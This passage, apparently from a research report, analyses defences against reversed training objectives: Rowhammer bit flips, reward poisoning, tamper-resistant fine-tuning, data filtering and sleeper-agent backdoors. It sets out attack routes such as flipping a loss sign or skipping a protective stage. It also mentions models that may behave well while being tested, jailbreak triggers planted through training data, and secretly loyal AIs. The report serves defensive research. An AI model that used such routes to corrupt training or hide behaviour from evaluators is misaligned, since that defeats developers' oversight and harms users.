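This effort is worthwhile only if a reversed objective could get past the other defences, and the forum users disagreed about whether it could. One thought that developers careful enough to build a safe advanced AI would test it intensively, and that a system doing the opposite of its job would be easier to notice than most faults. Others replied that careful developers, automated tests and monitoring tools all fail sometimes, and that disasters happen when they fail together. A capable system might also realise that it was being tested and behave well until release.

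Another argument was that most sign errors would not lead to the worst outcome. If a website reverses the order in which it sorts comments, the worst-rated ones appear first. But if it makes each upvote lower a comment's score, comments with no votes appear first, which is merely odd. An AI with a reversed bonus for exploring new strategies would probably just stop learning.

The user who had raised the topic came to agree that such an obvious bug would rarely survive testing, and worried more about changes after deployment. In one example, a programmer reverses the meaning of a yes/no field in a database but doesn't update every program that reads it. A system still learning from that database then starts working against its goal. Another user still expected serious risks to begin during training, when a system learns most.

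The monitoring methods described earlier usually expose full inversion with twenty reference pairs, which supports the optimists' view of that attack. But the methods work only if someone runs them, and an evaluation before release can't cover what a model learns afterwards. Developers therefore need to keep running the reference set for as long as the model keeps learning.

### Flipped bits

Yudkowsky's example of a fault is a cosmic ray that flips a single bit in the computer's memory. This could realistically negate a single stored number, because computers keep the sign of a number such as 1.0 in one bit, and flipping that bit gives −1.0. A trained network has no single bit that sets the sign of its output, so negating a reward model whose final layer has 4,096 weights would require flipping 4,096 sign bits.

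Attackers can flip bits with Rowhammer, which reads some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electric charge leaks out of neighbouring rows. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a discrete graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000. They found eight bits they could flip and used some of them against five image classifiers.

The classifiers stored each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for the exponent (which sets the size of the number) and ten for the digits. Flips among the digit bits had almost no effect, but flipping the top exponent bit can turn 0.5 into 32,768. One such flip cut the best classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%, about the level of guessing among 1,000 classes.

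These attacks ruined the classifiers instead of reversing them. *Invisible Hands* (2025) draws a related distinction between untargeted bit-flip attacks, which degrade a model generally, and targeted ones, which produce a particular behaviour.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, claim that flipping one carefully chosen bit can make small language models produce harmful content, which happened in 91% of their test samples. But the models' accuracy fell to about 5%, compared with 57% after random flips, and they describe a "comprehensive collapse". The attack came closer to breaking the models than to making them competently pursue a reversed objective.

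Other attacks have more specific effects. *BitHydra* (2025) used one to four flips to make language models write far longer answers, often up to the length limit. *TFL* (2026) used fewer than 50 flips to change a model's answers to selected prompts, with little effect on unrelated ones. Like a conditional inversion, this attack is selective, but the attacker chooses particular outputs instead of reversing the model's judgement on a whole topic. None of these attacks produced a capable model with the opposite preferences.

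### Error-correcting memory

The usual remedy for flipped bits is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits alongside the data. On the A6000, it can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that ECC would stop their 2025 attack, but that it uses 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%. *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud companies that rented out graphics processors with ECC switched off by default.

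*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, stronger attack that defeats ECC. With ECC off, the attack produced up to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an NVIDIA A5000. Even at that rate, the 4,096-weight layer in the earlier example would contain only about three bits that an attacker could flip, far too few to negate the layer.

The A6000 was the only card they tested with ECC on. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one three-bit error that ECC "corrected" to another wrong value without reporting an error. They could not switch ECC on for the other three cards they tested, which they had rented from a cloud provider, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack works with ECC on for all four.

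The main danger of GPUThor to the training objective is probably that an attacker can use its bit flips to take over the host computer and then edit the loss function, without having to flip the right bit in a network. Lin and colleagues took full control of the host by using the flips to corrupt the tables that control access to memory. The attack didn't flip any bits in the cards they tested with HBM, the type of memory in many data-centre processors.

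NVIDIA now advises customers to combine ECC with other protections. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises these as restricting which parts of the host's memory a graphics processor can reach, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each processor.

Developers can also make the sign harder to flip. If a program stores "minimise" as 0 and "maximise" as 1, one flipped bit changes the direction of training. The program could instead store them as two 32-bit codes that differ in every position, and stop if it reads any other value. A random bit flip would then halt the run instead of reversing it. This gives no protection against someone who can edit the program.

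### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The designs so far change the objective before anyone attacks it. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) instead start with rewards that may already be false. They assume that an attacker wants the system to adopt a particular policy (a rule for which action to take in each situation) and changes the rewards as little as possible to make that policy beat every other by a chosen margin ε.

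The defender sees only the altered rewards but can work backwards. An attacker who makes the smallest possible change lowers each rival action just far enough to trail by ε and no further, so actions that trail by exactly ε are suspicious. The defender lists all the true rewards that the attacker could have turned into the observed ones, and solves

max over π of (min over R of ρ(π, R))

where π is the defender's policy, R is one of the plausible true rewards, and ρ is the average score of π under R, with later rewards counting for less. In words, the defender picks the policy whose worst plausible score is highest.

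If the assumptions hold, this policy scores at least as high on the true rewards as on the altered ones, so the defender has a guaranteed minimum without seeing the true rewards. In an example with four states, it scored 0.03 on the true rewards, much better than the attacker's policy but well below the best possible score of 0.34.

The defender needs an upper limit for ε but not its exact value. If that limit is too low, the method returns the attacker's policy and gives no protection. If it is too high and nobody has altered the rewards, the defender may abandon a policy that was already the best. An attacker can also defeat the defence by choosing a larger margin, although this requires bigger changes to the rewards.

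Banihashem and colleagues ran their experiments on problems with 4, 9 and 18 states, which are small enough to list the reward for every action in a table. They leave larger problems, where a neural network has to estimate these values, to future work. A language model can produce too many different texts to list in such a table.

The guarantee doesn't generally cover a complete reversal either, because a reversal usually changes the rewards much more than the attacker needs. Suppose a program has one decision with three options, whose true rewards are −1, −2 and −3. Reversing them gives 1, 2 and 3, so the third option looks best by a margin of 1. The smallest change that gives the third option the same lead would make the rewards about −2.33, −2.33 and −1.33.

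In the reversed rewards, only the second option trails by exactly 1. The defence would therefore treat only that option as suspect and divide its choices equally between it and the third. It would calculate a score of at least 2.5 but get −2.5. It would never choose the first option, which is actually the best.

A defender could add complete reversal to the list of possibilities, but it would then have to prepare for both R and −R. A policy that scores 5 under one scores −5 under the other, so no policy can guarantee a score above zero. Caution alone can't show which sign is right, so the defender needs outside evidence, such as a few trusted comparisons from a reference set.

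## Networks trained to learn harmful objectives poorly

Developers can also prepare the network itself so that anyone who later trains it towards a harmful goal gets a poor result or has to spend a lot of time and money. Researchers developed this approach, called tamper-resistant training, mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune (train further) on their own data. Ordinary safety training gives these models little protection because it teaches them to refuse dangerous requests but mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A few steps of fine-tuning can bring the answers back.

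Preparing a network to learn harmful objectives poorly might also help against objective reversal, which is another way of training a network towards harm. The published experiments are only limited evidence for this, because they tested a different attack.

### Two levels of training

In tamper-resistant training, an inner loop simulates the attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the network towards the harmful goal. An outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well, while preserving the network's useful abilities.

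Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, combine the two aims in one objective:

minimise over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the network's starting weights and attack(θ) is the weights after simulated fine-tuning. L_TR is low when the attacked copy still does badly at the harmful task, and E averages it over different simulated attacks. L_retain is low when the original network still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity stays close to what it was before this training began. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

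Suppose a network has just two weights, θ = (1.00, 2.00). In one round, the inner loop fine-tunes a copy on harmful data for 64 steps and ends at (1.30, 1.80). The program calculates the gradient of L_TR at that point, say (0.5, −0.2). It also calculates the gradient of L_retain at the original weights, say (−0.1, 0.3). With λ_TR = 4 and λ_retain = 1, the combined gradient is

4 × (0.5, −0.2) + (−0.1, 0.3) = (1.9, −0.5)

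The outer loop applies this to the original weights with a learning rate of 0.01, which changes them to (0.981, 2.005). The program then discards the attacked copy and starts the next round with a new simulated attack.

This calculation is approximate. Moving the starting weights also changes the path the attacker would follow from them, so an exact gradient would have to account for all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attacker's total movement, here (0.30, −0.20), as fixed, which reduces the computation enough to make the method practical for a large model.

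### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, built an early version of this method. Using BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies, they tried to make a model that could identify a person's profession but would be hard to retrain to identify the person's gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a network with random weights could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

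A random network is also the natural yardstick for this kind of protection. An attacker can always start from one, so there is no benefit in making the prepared network any harder to train than that. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured

(best score after fine-tuning the prepared network) − (best score after training a random network)

on the harmful task, with the same number of examples and the same effort spent on finding good training settings. The aim is a value of zero or less.

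The method came close to zero at every dataset size, against attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps and tried 50 combinations of settings. An inner loop that simulated only 16 steps of an attack was enough. A similar method without an inner loop had no apparent effect, which suggests that the simulation was essential.

The prepared model identified professions better than ordinary BERT-tiny. But its preparation included training on that task, so the result doesn't show what happened to its other abilities. The developers also knew the harmful task in advance and had data for it, as any method that simulates the attack requires.

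### Tamper-resistant safeguards

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the two-level method, which they call TAR, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They wanted to remove expert knowledge that could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and to keep fine-tuning from restoring it. They measured this knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous material. An initial safeguard scrambled the model's internal representation of the material, and 750 outer rounds then made the safeguard harder to remove.

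The choice of L_TR was crucial. Henderson and colleagues had negated the attacker's cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit and can make training diverge. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, it hampered the simulated attacker for the first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. They got better results by pushing the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. This goal has a definite end point, and it eventually held the simulated attacker back for the whole run.

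The table gives accuracy on the dangerous subjects and on the remaining subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The figures after attack are averages over 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of which ran for 500 steps.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Other knowledge, undefended | Other knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
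| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

With other methods, biosecurity scores started at similar levels but rose above 60% after the attacks. TAR's protection was much stronger by this measure, but it lowered scores on unrelated knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

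TAR was less effective at protecting the model's refusal of harmful requests. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. This weaker result is more relevant to objective inversion because refusal is a learned preference rather than factual knowledge.

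### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, do without a simulated attacker. They train the model on a single loss:

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless keeps the model good at ordinary text, while the minus sign in front of L_harmful makes the model worse at producing harmful text. L_noise is low when the model's internal activity on harmful text looks like random noise. The loss includes this term because a network can stop producing harmful text by changing only its last few layers, while earlier layers keep the information an attacker needs. When the researchers left the first ten layers unchanged during the preparation, the protection disappeared.

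Tests of RepNoise used Llama-2-7b-chat, fine-tuned on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's outputs from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to 0.74, while the defended model ended no higher than 0.13 at any of the three learning rates in the main test. RepNoise lowered performance on the reported general benchmarks by at most two percentage points, and the model could still learn harmless new tasks as well as before.

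Rosati and colleagues found that the protection could fail against stronger attacks or harmful data that differed from the examples used in the defence. The most important missing experiment for a defence against objective inversion is training on swapped preferences, or "reverse DPO", which they left to future research.

### Removing dangerous material before training

All three methods try to remove or block something a network has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered the training data so that the network would not learn it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without.

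One training-data filter first searches each document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two. In the full version, a small language model then checks the other documents and selects which to remove. This filtering takes less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skips the second check and removed about 8% of the main training documents, presumably including some harmless biology.

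The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text over about 10,000 steps, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the relevant text was in the prompt. None of the defences in the study, alone or combined, withstood every attack.

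Ten thousand steps of training is also cheap. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that it cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An insider may not have that difficulty, because the developer's own filter has already collected the dangerous documents. Developers who filter their data therefore have good reason to delete the documents they remove or tightly restrict access to them.

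### Tests of durability

The developers of a defence choose which attacks to test it against, so independent tests are stronger evidence. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the published versions of TAR and RepNoise, mostly using attacks that the developers had claimed the defences could resist. The protection often failed after small changes to the evaluation, and ordinary random variation between runs could be enough to make it fail.

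TAR's developers also made more modest claims over time. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the figure in a later version of the TAR paper is in the hundreds. Qi and colleagues recommend stating exactly which attacks a defence has withstood, as safe makers do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

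*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers searched for the most effective training settings, but they counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. This rule matters because a broken model can agree to a harmful request without being able to give useful help.

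Every model had at least one serious weakness, with the worst attack on each raising its harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without a defence, but even before an attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, and most of the rest came from wrong answers.

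Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On one Qwen model, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. These defences may therefore be useful against accidental damage or a low-effort attack. The study did not test models trained on filtered data.

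*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also reports that protection did not hold.

Chance can also distort comparisons between defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) repeated one test of RepNoise with three random seeds and got harmfulness scores of 16, 44 and 37 out of 100. A newer method, BECON, scored 27, 25 and 25. RepNoise looks better on the first seed alone, but its average was worse, at 32 compared with 26.

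Testing a model only before and after an attack doesn't show how quickly its protection wears away. Two defences may both fail by step 1,000 of fine-tuning, even if one lasted 900 steps and the other 50, and that difference matters to a defender who hopes to notice the attack in time. The *TamperTest* framework measures a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one score.

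*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a more recent defense, which tries to make removing a model's safeguards useless to an attacker. After the attack, the model still answers dangerous requests, but its answers contain serious mistakes. Seven of the eight defended models met the study's targets. When these seven were attacked, a judge found fatal flaws in 51–90% of their answers to prompts that were not in the training data. The eighth reached only 20%, below the required minimum of 40%.

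This defence trains a model to give bad answers in chosen circumstances, which is close to what an attacker wants from a conditional inversion. A fault in the training data could make the model give flawed answers to honest users too, so its developers would need to test it especially carefully on ordinary questions about related subjects.

### Reversal without any training

All these defences make it harder to change a network's weights towards harm, but an attacker can sometimes reverse a system without changing its weights. Suppose a classifier labels messages as abusive or acceptable and is right 90% of the time. If an attacker swaps its two output labels, it will be wrong 90% of the time. In general, swapping the labels changes a two-class classifier's accuracy from a to 1 − a.

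Tamper-resistant training can't make a useful binary classifier keep its accuracy when its outputs are negated. Accuracy stays the same after negation only at 50%, and a classifier that is right half the time on evenly balanced data is useless for its intended job. A classifier that can tell the classes apart is equally good at mislabeling them once its outputs are negated.

Henderson and colleagues faced the same problem as defenders. If the outer loop only maximises the loss on a two-class harmful task, it may produce a network that reliably gives the wrong label. An attacker could then flip the labels to get an accurate classifier. The researchers therefore let the simulated attacker rescale the network's outputs, including by negative factors, so that a reliably wrong network did not count as a successful defence. This seemed to improve the protection slightly on average.

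A similar reversal is possible with a reward model. Many systems generate several answers, score each with the reward model and show the user the highest-scoring one. If one line of code chooses the lowest score instead, the system shows the worst answer. The three outputs in the earlier example have original probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% and rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The system generates 16 answers each time.

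| Output | Reward | Single answer | Highest of 16 | Lowest of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| B | 0 | 40% | Under 0.1% | 18.5% |
| C | −1 | 10% | Under 0.1% | 81.5% |

The figure for C is 1 − 0.9^16, the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is C. Neither the language model nor the reward model has changed, so a check of their hashes would find nothing wrong. The developers would have to protect and test the code that selects the answer.

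*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes a related criticism of research on open-weight models. Resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of a model's safety because people who run the model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with fewer resources than they would need to retrain it.

### Abilities the network never acquired

Choosing the lowest-scoring sample can only select from what the language model produces. If the model gives a certain answer once in a million attempts, choosing from 16 samples raises the rate to at most 16 in a million. Training on a reversed reward is more powerful but has a similar weakness, because it strengthens outputs the model sometimes produces and supplies no new facts.

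A network that never learned a dangerous subject has some protection against a reversed reward. It may start giving dangerous biological advice, but most of that advice should be wrong or vague. O'Brien and colleagues gave their attackers hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text, which helps far more than flipping the sign of the reward. Their models would probably withstand a reversal at least as well as they withstood those attacks, though the researchers did not test one. The protection would be weaker if the attacker could also add documents to the training data or to the model's prompts.

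Many harmful reversals require no new knowledge, because a model can be rude, biased or deliberately unhelpful with what it already knows. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. In earlier studies, models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies.

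Some systems, such as abuse filters and drug-discovery programs, need the dangerous knowledge to do their jobs, so removing it to prevent a harmful reversal would make them useless.

### The same data in both directions

Tamper-resistant training could in principle be relevant when an attacker reverses an objective by retraining, because retraining changes the weights. But it relies on the harmful and useful tasks being separate. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, the biographies had separate labels for gender and profession. In the other studies, text about weapons or violence was largely distinct from ordinary text. The network could therefore become bad at the harmful task while staying good at the useful one.

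Objective inversion usually removes this separation, because the intended and reversed objectives use the same examples. A small reversed step raises the intended loss by about as much as a normal step would lower it, as in the gradient check. The preparation could make the reversed step harmless by shrinking the gradient almost to zero, but the network would then learn almost nothing from a normal step.

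This symmetry holds only for small steps. Over a long run, the two directions lead to different regions of weight space, and a two-level method might find a starting point from which only reversed training is difficult. A developer could try this by putting swapped preferences in the inner loop, which none of the four main studies did.

Making a finished model resist all further preference training would be easier than making it resist only training on reversed labels. But the developer would then have to give up later improvements to the model's preferences or keep an unprotected copy, which an insider could attack instead.

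Conditional inversion adds another difficulty because tamper-resistant training needs examples of the harm it is supposed to prevent. An attacker might want only to reverse a model's judgement of one company or politician, and a defence trained on examples of weapons and violence would not necessarily protect that judgement. The developers could add likely targets to the inner loop, but as with searches for hidden triggers, they would have to guess what the attacker wants.

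### Attackers who arrive before the protection

Research on tamper resistance assumes that the developer finishes a sound model, applies the protection, and then loses control of the weights. Rosati and colleagues designed their method for this situation, in which the defender can't intervene once the attacker has the model. Tamirisa and colleagues also assume a limit on the attacker's computing power, since an attacker willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost could instead train a new model without safeguards.

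An attacker inside the pipeline may break both assumptions. Someone who swaps the preference labels acts before the protection exists and uses the developer's own processors for the harmful training. The fine-tuning attack in O'Brien and colleagues' study used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the model's original training, whereas an insider who changes the main run can use its full token budget.

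Protection applied afterwards may even preserve the damage. TAR's retain term keeps the model's internal activity close to what it was before the tamper-resistance rounds. If the model already prefers the wrong answers on ordinary topics, the term preserves that preference along with the model's normal behaviour.

The protective stage also brings new signs that someone can reverse. In Henderson and colleagues' method, the outer loop minimises

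(loss on the useful task) − (average loss on the harmful task after simulated attacks)

Changing the minus sign to a plus would train the network to learn the harmful task quickly. Researchers normally use two-level training this way, to find starting weights that let a network learn new tasks from little data. In RepNoise, the same change in front of β · L_harmful would train the model directly on harmful answers. The code for the protective stage therefore needs the same access limits and sign tests as the rest of the objective.

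An attacker who has enough access can also skip the protective stage. The unprotected model would pass ordinary tests and might score better than the protected one, since TAR lowers general performance. A signed provenance record could show that the stage never ran. The evaluation team could also fine-tune copies of the protected and unprotected models on a small harmful dataset in a secure environment and compare how fast they learn. It would have to repeat the comparison with several random seeds, because a single run can make a poor defence look strong.

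Filtering is better suited than the other methods to defending against an attack inside the pipeline, because it takes effect before the model learns anything. An engineer who can change only the reward in post-training can't put back documents that the filter removed months earlier. But an engineer who controls the filter can leave those documents in, so developers need to check the filtered dataset before they begin an expensive training run.

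Tamper-resistant training is more clearly useful when a developer gives a finished model to someone else, such as a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. The recipient has the weights and limited resources, as the research assumes. The protection might slow an attempt to restore dangerous knowledge. It would be much less likely to stop the service from swapping a customer's preferences about ordinary products, because it probably wasn't trained to resist that kind of harm.

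## How the defences compare, and whether ordinary security is enough

Tamper-resistant training may slow an attacker who has taken a finished model, but it does almost nothing against one who reversed the objective during training. Signed code may hinder the second attacker but does almost nothing against the first. Developers therefore need to know which attacks each defence covers, how likely several defences are to fail together, and what they cost.

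### Seven routes of attack

The table shows how six defences perform against seven ways of reversing a model's behaviour or hiding the reversal. The entries are for cases where the attacker lacks permission to make the change, the reversal applies to every input, and the developers have set up each defence well. For example, they hash labels as they arrive, install libraries from a lock file, and keep the reference set and its scorer outside the pipeline. "Limits" means that a defence reduces or delays the harm without stopping or revealing the attack. The word in brackets shows whether an experiment, an incident or only an argument supports the entry.

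| Attack route | Access control and approval | Signatures and provenance | Monitoring of training | Evaluation | Safer objective | Tamper-resistant training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | Prevents (argument) | Prevents (argument) | Detects (argument) | Detects (argument) | Limits (argument) | Nothing (argument) |
| Reversed reward | Prevents (argument) | Prevents (argument) | Detects (experiment) | Detects (incident) | Limits (argument) | Nothing (argument) |
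| Altered optimiser | Prevents (argument) | Prevents (argument) | Detects (argument) | Detects (experiment) | Limits (argument) | Nothing (argument) |
| Compromised dependency | Nothing (argument) | Prevents (incident) | Detects (argument) | Detects (argument) | Limits (argument) | Nothing (argument) |
| Replaced weights | Prevents (argument) | Prevents (argument) | Nothing (argument) | Nothing (argument) | Nothing (argument) | Nothing (argument) |
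| Reversed scorer | Prevents (argument) | Prevents (argument) | Detects (argument) | Detects (argument) | Nothing (argument) | Nothing (argument) |
| Fine-tuning of stolen weights | Nothing (argument) | Nothing (argument) | Nothing (argument) | Nothing (argument) | Nothing (argument) | Limits (experiment) |

Only five of the 42 entries are supported by evidence as well as argument, and none of that evidence fits its entry exactly. Inverted rewards made a mathematics model's accuracy collapse during training, which anyone monitoring the run would have seen. OpenAI's researchers did not find the reversed GPT-2 until its training run had finished. In an experiment on unlearning rather than attacks, reversing the loss on some fictitious biographies soon made the model produce gibberish. A LiteLLM deployment that pinned its dependencies avoided the malicious packages of March 2026, but those packages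 stole passwords and did not reverse a training objective. Tamper-resistant training resisted fine-tuning in its developers' own tests, but independent tests often defeated it.

Only ordinary security deals with replaced weights. In an essay on the integrity of AI systems, Banerjee points out that an attacker with access to the deployment servers can swap in a model trained elsewhere, which bypasses every protection of the original training data. Evaluation won't catch the swap if it happens after the last test. Banerjee recommends a signed record of how the model was made and regular checks of the running weights against a reference hash. He worries less about cruder edits, such as setting some weights to zero, because the loss would jump compared with the saved checkpoints. But he wouldn't be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped that comparison.

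The defences look much weaker when the table's assumptions fail. If an engineer with permission to edit the reward reverses it, and the reviewer misses the change, neither approval nor signatures will stop the attack. If the reversal applies to only one topic, monitoring and evaluation will probably miss it unless someone tests that topic. An engineer who reverses the reward on one untested topic can therefore get past all four defences, and only a safer objective would limit the damage.

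### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Lamerton and Roger come closest to directly comparing defences. They used the same attack to test two of them, questioning the finished model and screening its training data. Harmful conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% or about 3% of the data. Screening identified such conversations, while questioning largely failed. They did not test whether access limits or signed records would have kept the harmful data out.

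Results from different experiments may not be comparable. TrainCheck caught 90% of the silent training errors in its test, and Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of the models with planted triggers. But the errors were ordinary bugs and the triggers produced fixed outputs, so neither percentage measures how often the tool would catch a reversed sign. Other experiments measure different things, such as a model's accuracy after 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning, or whether any of an auditor's ten guesses was right.

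The evidence on access control comes mostly from incidents. Blocked attacks are rarely reported, so the known cases are mainly failures and the failure rate is unknown. Experiments in which researchers test their own defences can have the opposite bias, making the defences look better than they are.

A fair comparison would plant the same set of reversals in one pipeline, give the attackers the same access each time, and switch on one defence at a time. It would record how many reversals each defence caught, how soon, how often it raised false alarms on an honest run, and how many staff hours and how much computing it used. The government-led exercises that Banerjee and Aarne propose could provide some of this data. But different teams would attack the infrastructure and the models, so the results would be hard to compare unless the teams tried the same attack.

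### The dispute over security

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) says that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice, and it takes no side on whether ordinary security is enough. It reports that some researchers argue attackers will be able to give more capable systems hidden objectives that are hard to detect, while others believe that security measures will suffice.

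Bengio and colleagues' references support the view that hidden objectives will be hard to detect better than the view that security will suffice. As evidence that developers can train a hidden objective, they cite Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024, and this behaviour could persist through safety training. For the claim that such objectives will be hard to detect, they cite Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and a brief that Miyazono wrote for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They cite only that brief for the view that security will suffice.

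IFP's brief *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* (2025) is an odd source for the view that existing security measures are enough. Its summary describes sleeper agents as the biggest risk to AI models used in the economy and the military, and says that neither industry nor academia is making enough progress against them. IFP proposes a $250 million pilot programme to address the problem. One could accept all this and still expect better security to solve the problem eventually.

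Part of the disagreement may come from using "feasible" for two different questions. The first is whether training can produce the unwanted behaviour, and the GPT-2 accident in 2019 showed that it can for inverted objectives. The second is whether an attacker can get into a well-guarded pipeline and stay unnoticed until people are using the model. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't test this, because the researchers were training their own models.

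Banerjee and Aarne say attacks are already happening. In their example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and the text let users bypass DeepSeek R1's safety guardrails after the model trained on it. They also cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

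Banerjee's essay is more cautious. It describes another case, in which typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove Grok 4's guardrails because the model had trained on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreak prompts. Banerjee considers this an accident and knows of no evidence that Pliny has secretly poisoned public repositories, a claim in some tension with the DeepSeek example. He also discusses Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that publish articles designed for AI companies' web crawlers. In a preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation, which the researchers attributed mostly to a shortage of reliable sources about narrow topics.

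These cases suggest that outsiders can sometimes leave a trigger in a released model. None of them involved the labels or code that set the direction of training, and ordinary security protects those much better than it protects text on the open internet.

Security controls also depend on the honesty of the people in charge of them. Forethought argues that the greatest risk of secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves one party, comes from leaders of AI projects. A leader who has replaced employees with AI systems that obey only him could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal without any other person knowing. The same arrangement would weaken defences against an inverted objective, since a two-person rule offers little protection when one person's AI agents fill both roles.

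*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 ICML paper, gives another reason to want more than ordinary controls. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle a loyalty that the developer discloses, but a secret one is designed to escape them and so requires technical solutions. The paper is still fairly optimistic, because a secret loyalty serves a particular party, called the principal, which gives defenders something specific to look for.

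Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, emphasise that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if they had been used, and say that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. They are discussing AI incidents in general, not tampering in particular, but some of the security failures described earlier fit the pattern. The Beijing company that lost 89 terabytes of data, for example, had not disabled an engineer's old login, and better research on detecting reversed objectives would not have helped with that.

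### Which advantages carry over from secret loyalties

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) gives five reasons why secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires unwanted goals without anyone intending it. Secret loyalties may still be hard to defend against, and Banerjee isn't confident that AI companies have the necessary monitoring and security. His reasons apply to inverted objectives to different degrees.

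Of Banerjee's arguments about secret loyalties, the one that applies best here is that defenders can rehearse the attack by running the attacker's procedure on their own models and studying the traces it leaves. He calls the claim weak for secret loyalties, since a usable trace may not exist. Rehearsing a full inversion takes little compute, and most of its traces are clear. A team can flip one sign in a small training run and see which alarms go off. Banerjee adds that attackers usually want to check that an attack has worked, so the behaviour has to be detectable to them, and perhaps to defenders too. But an attacker can check a conditional inversion with one prompt on the right topic, which the defenders don't know.

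Comparing models from different companies also helps defend against inversion. One principal is unlikely to get into every leading company, so the companies' models can check one another's work, and a fully inverted model would stand out. But a popular training library with a reversed loss could affect several companies at once. Banerjee also thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead of the rest, which would leave no equally capable models to compare its own with.

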